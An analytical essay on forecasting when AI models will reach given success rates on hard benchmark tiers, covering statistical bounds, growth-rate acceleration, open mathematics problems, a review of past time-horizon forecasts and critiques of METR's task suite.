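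A forecaster who wants a latest date needs other evidence, usually the spacing of easier tiers. Suppose the best model scores 50% on the tier below, and past tiers were 2 to 6 logits apart. Models would then reach 50% on the hard tier in one to three years. The three-year limit holds only if the next gap is no larger than the largest so far. An item response fit can't supply a latest date either. With no successes, the data alone give an infinite estimate of the tier's difficulty. A prior makes the estimate finite by pulling it towards the average, so it is probably too low for a very hard tier.

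### Repeated attempts

Running the model several times on each task can tighten the bound. If all ten attempts at each of 20 tasks fail, and the attempts are independent, the bound falls from 14% to 1.5%. The earliest date for 50% success then moves from 0.9 to 2.1 years away.

As METR's repeated runs showed, they usually aren't. The standard correction for grouped data is:

effective number of tasks = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

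Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number of attempts at each, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 attempts give about as much information as one attempt at each of 36 tasks. The bound is then 8%, and the earliest date is 1.2 years away. New tasks would therefore improve the forecast more than repeated attempts, although hard tasks are expensive to write.

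How the successes are spread across tasks matters as well as their number. Ten successes in 200 attempts at 20 tasks, if scattered over many of the tasks, suggest that much of the tier is becoming solvable at about the same time. If all ten are on the same task, the model has solved only 1 task in 20, and the forecast is about as uncertain as it was with a single attempt per task.

Forecasters also have to decide whether repeated attempts count towards success. If performance improves by 2 logits a year, going from a 5% chance of success per attempt to 50% takes 18 months. But if one success in ten independent attempts is enough, models need only a 6.7% chance per attempt to solve half of the tasks, which is an improvement of 0.3 logits and takes about two months. Allowing repeated attempts suits problems where software can check the answer, because failed attempts then waste only computation.

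### Partial credit

Partial credit can show progress on tasks that no model completes. Suppose a test has 20 tasks of five steps each, and the best model gets each step right half the time, independently. It completes about 3% of tasks on average, so it will probably score 0 or 1 out of 20. But it also makes 100 attempts at steps and succeeds on about 50, so its ability on the steps is much easier to measure.

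The forecaster then has to calculate the growth rate from steps too. If success on each step rises by 2 logits in a year, from 50% to 88%, the share of tasks completed rises from 3% to 53%, a gain of about 3.6 logits. A forecaster who applied 2 logits a year to the whole-task score would expect it to reach 50% in 1.7 years, but the per-step calculation gives less than a year.

Forecasting from an average over steps works badly if one step is much harder than the rest. A model might reliably complete the first four steps of a five-step proof but almost always fail the fifth, which would give it a partial score of 80% and a chance of finishing close to zero. Before using the average, a forecaster should check that models sometimes succeed on the hardest step.

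### Tasks that nobody can pass

Some tasks are impossible, and others have faulty marking that rejects correct answers. If only a share c of the tier can be scored as solved, the formula becomes:

score = c × σ(θ − b)

However able models become, the score can't exceed c. For a tier where the best model scores 5% today, at 2 logits a year, the dates are:

| Share of tasks a model can pass (c) | Years to a 50% score | Years to an 80% score |
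|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.6 | never |
| 60% | 2.0 | never |

A few flawed tasks hardly affect a forecast of when models will score 50%, but they can ruin a forecast for 80% or more because they cap the score a model can reach. Evaluators usually find such tasks only when models are good enough to expose them. Scores then level off below 100%, and successive models keep failing the same tasks. Benchmark maintainers can inspect those tasks and remove the broken ones. METR dropped flawed tasks when it revised its suite in January 2026 (*METR Time Horizons*).

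Open problems in mathematics can be impossible in a stricter sense, because the standard axioms may allow neither a proof nor a disproof. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows the status of 1,221 Erdős problems in October 2026. Mathematicians had shown that three of the 645 unresolved problems (0.5%) were independent of the axioms, but nobody knows how many of the others are too.

Marking errors in the model's favour distort the forecast more when successes are rare. If the one success in 20 came from a checker that accepted a wrong answer, the true result is zero out of 20. The earliest date for 50% then moves from 0.6 to 0.9 years, and the forecast no longer has a latest date. Checking a single success by hand is therefore one of the easiest ways to improve this kind of forecast.

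### How fast ability is growing

A growth rate from past years may be too low for the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If 2 logits a year was the rate in that earlier period, the new rate is 4, and every wait is half as long:

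| Result on the hard tier | Target | Years at 2 logits a year | Years at 4 logits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 50% | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.3) | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| 1 of 20 | 80% | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0) |
| 0 of 20 | 50% | at least 0.9 | at least 0.5 |
| 0 of 20 | 80% | at least 1.6 | at least 0.8 |

A forecaster who measured growth over the past twelve months shouldn't double it, since the faster pace is already in the data.

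The factor of two is uncertain. It comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. After one success in 20 tasks, the central estimate for reaching 50% is 14 months at a factor of 1.3 and 6 months at a factor of 3. That range is narrower than the one that comes from having only 20 tasks, which is 3 to 20 months at the doubled rate.

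When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. This factor is better for forecasting the best model from any company, and it gives a central estimate of about 13 months. METR suggests that the factor may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Doubling the rate is therefore easier to defend for the hard tier of a benchmark than for projects whose success is a matter of judgment.

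Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the rate could keep rising past its new level. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. That leaves better algorithms, which Cotra estimates are arriving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI doesn't supply, so their own work would have to go four to nine times as fast. That figure has to rise as they use up the easier ideas, just to keep progress at the doubled rate. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The acceleration could compound if better models keep speeding up the researchers.

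*METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's assessment shows no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, though growth could still slow in 2027.

If the growth rate rises exponentially, the date formula changes to:

years = ln(1 + k × gap / g) / k

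Here g is today's rate and k sets how fast it rises, with k = 0.69 if it doubles every year. If the rate starts at 4 logits a year and doubles annually, the central estimate for reaching one success in 20 falls from 0.7 to 0.6 years, and the late end of the interval falls from 1.7 to 1.1 years. Compounding therefore changes the forecast much more for a tier far beyond current models than for one they are about to solve. The right curve is hard to identify from past data, because curves that look alike over two years of data can be far apart three years later. Epoch AI fitted several curves to its capability measures, including a straight line, a line with a bend, a power law and an exponential.

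### Open mathematics problems

Unsolved math problems form a tier with no difficulty scale. Nobody knows how long a person would take to solve one, and the available rankings measure importance rather than difficulty. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks them by importance, as judged by language models, and warns that the ranking is not a forecast of which will be solved next. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark that sorts open problems into tiers by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be.

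*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Frequent mentions show that a problem is well known, and perhaps that many people have tried it, but they don't show how far its difficulty exceeds a given model's ability in logits.

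A forecast based only on history would have been far too low. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that half were resolved within about 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve 0.3 of 100 problems in six months, about a hundredth of the actual number. Bergal warns of several biases, such as that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Correcting for them could not plausibly close the gap, because the 117-year figure describes human mathematicians and doesn't account for the growth of AI ability.

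A tier-based forecast would have come closer. Suppose that in early June 2026 models had solved none of the 100 problems. Their success rate would probably have been below 3%, which is at least 2.7 logits short of 32%. The forecast would then have put 32 solutions at least 16 months away at 2 logits a year, or at least 8 months away at 4 logits a year. Both dates are later than the actual one, but the second is fairly close.

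The comparison is in one respect an unfair test of the formula, because a benchmark score usually counts one attempt by one model, while djbinder's count includes any solution, whoever found it and however many attempts it took. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, ten independent attempts at each of the 100 problems would solve about 26 of them with no growth in ability. A forecast of such a count has to include the number of attempts, which laboratories rarely disclose.

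By August, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, mostly less interesting ones. Starting from that 6%, a forecaster would have expected AI to solve about a third of the 50 within a year at 2 logits a year, or within six months at 4 logits a year (95% interval 3 to 11 months). That would have been a useful warning that AI might soon solve many open problems. The forecaster still could not have given a date for the 100 most-discussed problems, because nobody had measured how much harder they were than Epoch AI's 50.

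The starting score also depends on which problems the developer chooses. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372, or 9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The two rates are 2.1 logits apart, about a year of progress at 2 logits a year. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions, which lowers the 9% to about 6%, and another 27% solved special cases. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions without a count of failures "a numerator without a denominator", so they gave every model the same problems and budget. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses lists that mathematicians drew up in advance, such as Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. These lists also fix the denominator, but they don't fix the number of attempts.

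The forecast also could not have identified which problems AI would solve. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, all lie on a single line. One of OpenAI's October results was a model's proof of a weaker statement, that none of these zeros lie in part of the strip around that line. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote of having thought such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, djbinder reports, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. A difficulty scale based on expectations like Santens's would have placed both results far out of reach.

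The weaker result was a form of partial credit, and in hindsight it gave six weeks' warning. But ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved, and a forecaster in October had no way to tell which of them would soon be solved completely.

Mathematicians could build a rough difficulty scale by judging which of two problems is harder, much as ProofAtlas's language models judge which is more important. If they included recently solved problems, the solution dates would help convert the judgments into logits. Forecasters could then test the scale on the next problems to be solved, provided the mathematicians had compared them before anyone announced the solutions.

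## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

A time-horizon forecast can go wrong in three ways. The difficulty scale may be wrong, for example because the recorded human times are too long. The difficulty-response curve may not have the shape the forecaster assumed. Or ability may grow faster or slower than expected.

Several forecasts are now old enough to check. Two come from Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 review, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The others come from Cotra, AI 2027 (a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project), and a February 2026 forum post.

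| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: 80% horizon at the end of 2025 | 4 hours | 27 minutes | Growth rate, then curve shape |
| Greenblatt's fast case: 50% horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | Growth rate, then difficulty scale |
| Greenblatt's revised trend: 50% horizon in September 2026 | 11.5 hours | about 40 hours | Growth rate, then difficulty scale |
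| Cotra: 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 80 hours, if the trend holds | Growth rate |
| Forum post: 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | about 12 hours | Difficulty scale |

### Too fast, then too slow

AI 2027 assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the scenario's line reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The commenter couldn't see how any model would close an eightfold gap in time. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon of any model, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, 3.2 doublings short of the forecast.

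About a third of that miss came from Opus 4.5's unusually flat curve. At the usual ratio of 5 between the 50% and 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 4 hours implies a 50% horizon of 20 hours. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings short. The flat curve accounts for the other 1.1 doublings, though the regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 may have exaggerated the flatness.

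The scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark. Another commenter noted that it predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual best was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. Measured in logits, models had made a little under half of the predicted gain.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring 8-hour horizons by August. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings shorter. Greenblatt responded by forecasting a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years, although horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year. This forecast implied two-week horizons at the start of 2028. Greenblatt also cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

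This correction went too far. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling every 170 days gives a horizon of 11.5 hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month with a horizon of about 40 hours, so the forecast was 1.8 doublings too low, after the earlier one had been too high by the same amount. Part of both misses comes from the difficulty scale. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, which reduces each miss to 1.2 doublings. METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks again, so some of the remaining second miss may also come from a change of scale.

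### Forecasts from early 2026

When Cotra made predictions on 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra gave a higher median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5, the horizon would double every 5.7 months at the median, every 8.2 months at the 20th percentile and every 4.3 months at the 80th.

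Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within weeks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence on its own, because the lower end of its interval (5.3 to 66 hours) was barely above Opus 4.5's estimate. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which made it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

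GPT-6 Astra reached the January forecast's 80th percentile with more than three months of the year left. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest will be about 80 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be too low by a factor of more than three, and the March guess would be slightly too high. Most of the January error came from assuming too low a growth rate. Horizons on METR's original tasks had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and extrapolating at that rate would have produced a forecast of about 60 hours. Cotra and Greenblatt both chose a rate between the recent one and the slower historical one, and both would have been closer using the recent rate.

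*METR time horizons now 10x year*, also from early 2026, did use the recent rate, estimating that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which matches the rate Faisal gives for METR's November update, so the estimate of current growth was accurate. The slowdown that the post also predicted had not appeared by then.

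The February forum post tried to predict METR's results before METR published them. Its author added four benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), refitted it, and used eight models from 2025 to convert capability into horizons. The method put Claude Opus 4.6 far above the 7.9 hours that the author's social media followers expected on average. The main reason was a single high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The author suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering results, and his or her own guess was 8.7 hours.

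Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. Adding it to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder, which moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Gemini took the lead with a predicted 11 hours. One new set of scores could reorder the predictions because too few models had attempted the two benchmarks to estimate their difficulty reliably. METR later estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, about 40% above the author's guess, but the estimate's confidence interval is so wide that the result hardly tests the method.

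### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

All of these forecasts predict results on benchmark tasks. When METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it warned that the link between the rapid gains and real-world impact was unclear. Models at the time couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into the METR horizons they imply, and argues that these correspond poorly to the companies' internal records of AI use. At 80% success, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The best capability score on 1 September 2026 converts to 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

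These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons converted from the companies' own models are between 6 and 7 hours.

OpenAI's staff delegated research tasks to AI agents, which completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November that also covers agent usage, researchers' time, code and experiments. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google found that AI had not significantly accelerated its research end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

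Staff choose the tasks they delegate, unlike the tasks in a benchmark. OpenAI reported in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers delegate harder two-hour jobs as models improve, the success rate on two-hour jobs can stay flat even though the models are getting better. This might partly explain another of Naam's findings, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The trend implies only about one doubling in that time, so a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide much of that growth.

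If OpenAI's two figures describe the same set of tasks, they also give a rough estimate of how success falls as tasks get longer. Success of 46% at about 2.8 hours and 80% at 12 minutes implies that success falls by 0.4 logits per doubling of task length, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes. That is 11 times the 80% horizon, whereas the usual ratio on METR's tasks is about 5.

The flatter curve helps reconcile OpenAI's two posts. In September, OpenAI said its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. With a slope of 0.4, agents that fail more than half of tasks that take two to four hours would still complete about 20% of those that take three working days.

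### Three objections to the comparison

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may not be the right measure, and this objection is strong against the largest ratios. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would require a 50% horizon of over 130 hours, more than three times METR's figure for Astra. But Naam's conversion gives 6 to 7 hours for the companies' own models, which is close to METR's result. Using 8 hours instead of the ECI-based estimate still leaves a gap of about 40 times at OpenAI.

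The 80% figures are also sensitive to how difficulty rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in METR's suite get hardly any harder between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes reflects almost the same ability as one of 30 minutes, and a slight improvement in the models would cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

The next objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic can't settle this, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such a lead couldn't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own work. It could affect only the comparison with the best model of 1 September.

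Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models aren't far enough behind Anthropic's for the objection to hold. If AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, there should be a large effect at OpenAI too. OpenAI's data show that researchers' use of coding agents has risen by about 900% since July and lines of code changed per person roughly eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

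The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, which caps the success rate and affects 80% horizons most. If no agent can complete 13% of OpenAI's tasks, for instance because they rest on a mistaken idea, METR's usual slope of 0.6 fits both of OpenAI's figures. Agents would then succeed half the time on possible tasks of about 3.2 hours. A small share of impossible tasks could explain the whole difference in the curve's shape, but it would still leave a 12-fold gap between 3.2 hours and GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours.

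OpenAI and METR measure task length differently, which could explain much of that gap. OpenAI's figures are for researchers who know the work, while METR's are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. At those rates, 3.2 hours of a researcher's time would be 16 to 58 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes 40. Nobody has measured the conversion rate or the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI, so this shows only that the two sets of results could be compatible. OpenAI could test this by paying outside contractors to attempt a sample of its delegated tasks.

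### How realistic METR's tasks are

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also focuses its criticism on METR's human times. It argues that they are so inflated, and come from so few people, that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions. METR recruited mostly through its employees' professional networks and paid by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task earned a speed bonus, so an average participant still earned more by working slowly.

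METR also reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, because time spent on instructions makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for a model.

Inflating all recorded task times by the same factor would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Witkin argues that the inflation may be uneven, since specialists probably save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. If specialists need the full recorded time for a 4-minute task but only a fifth of it for a 4-hour task, a measured rise in horizon from 4 minutes to 4 hours is really 3.6 doublings, not 5.9. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 5.9 months.

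ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is evidence against the claim that uncertain human times make the trend meaningless, but it didn't test for this bias. Testing for it would require timing specialists on the long tasks. Any effect would be smaller if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are too clean. Software can score them all, they involve no other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR had itself listed these differences from real work and had given each task of a minute or more a "messiness" score based on 16 factors. No model in the original study solved more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

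Automatic scoring can overstate how often a model's work is usable. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. At that rate, maintainers would accept only 40% of the work of a model that passes the tests on 80% of tasks, a loss of 1.8 logits, or three doublings of task length at METR's usual slope. If maintainers reject half of the passing changes however easy the task is, the model's success rate can't exceed 50%, so it has no 80% horizon.

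A commenter on Witkin's article replied that the chart clearly contains some information, and that critics would help more by predicting how far the trend will generalise. Some sceptics had expected exponential growth to be confined to software, and the commenter thinks METR's later study of other fields probably proved them wrong. The commenter also proposed testing Witkin's claim about pay by timing a new group of engineers with different incentives. Another commenter argued that the values on the vertical axis matter little if growth is exponential. They do matter little for the doubling time, but a forecaster needs them to predict a date for a specific project.

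### A harder tier or a different scale

If messy tasks are just harder tasks on the same scale, the models that lead on clean tasks should also lead on messy ones, and each new generation should gain about the same number of logits on both. A forecaster could then measure the gap once and add the same delay to every forecast date. A 12-fold gap in horizon is 3.6 doublings, which adds about 13 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. If messy work depends on a different ability, the gap will change over time, and a forecaster can't use a trend in benchmark results to predict when AI will do messy work.

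Some evidence supports a single scale. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier half of METR's tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. Time horizons for operating a computer were far shorter than those for software but grew about as fast.

Cotra's examples also suggest that agents can complete longer software tasks when the instructions are precise. By early March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, with imperfect results. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The best measured horizon on METR's less precisely specified tasks was then about 12 hours, so precise instructions seem to double the horizon at least three times. But these examples were selected successes, with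 no count of similar projects that failed.

Other evidence suggests a separate scale. Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setting. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it might have missed a change. The widening gap that Naam reports at OpenAI would be stronger evidence if the delegated tasks had stayed the same.

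*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. A high ECI score is evidently not enough for this work, but knowing that every model fell short doesn't show whether the stronger models came closer to the standard than the weaker ones.

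Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment in METR's November update. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the results, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

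A score of zero, such as the failure to design a useful evaluation, can't show whether models are improving. Scoring arguments is more useful for forecasting because a model can be partly right, so METR can track how quickly successive models approach human performance. If they improve at the same rate as in METR's software results, that would support a single scale.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that capability has no agreed unit, which limits how precise such a comparison can be. For example, nobody can say that judgment is improving exactly half as fast as programming. But the order of the models doesn't depend on the unit. If the best programming models repeatedly do worse on judgment tasks than models that are weaker at programming, the two kinds of work can't share a scale.

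A fair test also has to keep the messy tasks fixed while the models change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, which randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People chose the approach and steered the work, as in most real research, but a script's running time is easy to measure. METR could repeat the experiment on a task whose results experts have to judge, such as designing an evaluation, to see whether the newer model saves as much time.
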